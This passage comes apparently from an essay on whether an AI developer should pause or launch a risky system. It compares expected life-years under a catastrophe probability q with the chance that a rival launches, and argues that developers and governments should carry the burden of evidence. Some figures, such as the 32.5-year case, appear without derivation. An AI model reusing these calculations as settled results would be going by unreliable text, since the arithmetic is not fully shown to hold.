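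Waiting can also be dangerous in ways that are hard to estimate. Suppose the developer could pause for six years, and in the worst case its research during the pause would achieve nothing. The person with 40 years left would live through those six years and then face the same range for q, so they could expect between 39 and 49.8 years. That is better than the 37.5 to 49.8 years from launching now. But a rival might respond to the pause by launching a system with a 35% risk at once. If the probability of that could be as high as 50%, the worst case for waiting falls to

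0.5 × 39 + 0.5 × 32.5 ≈ 35.8 years,

and a cautious evaluator would launch. The verdict changes when the upper bound on the rival's probability passes about 23%.

A developer that relies on a 50% chance that someone else will launch should have to support that figure with evidence others can check. Governments should likewise have to support their claims about what a pause would achieve, especially when they order a pause that some people will not live to see end.

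It therefore seems fair to count ignorance against developers when they could remove it with reasonable effort. If a three-month test would show whether q is nearer 0.4% or 25%, a developer that skips it can't defend the launch by saying that the evidence was unclear. It is harder to say that the ignorance remaining after every reasonable test should count only against the developer, because it affects the older person's complaint against waiting as well as the child's complaint against launching.
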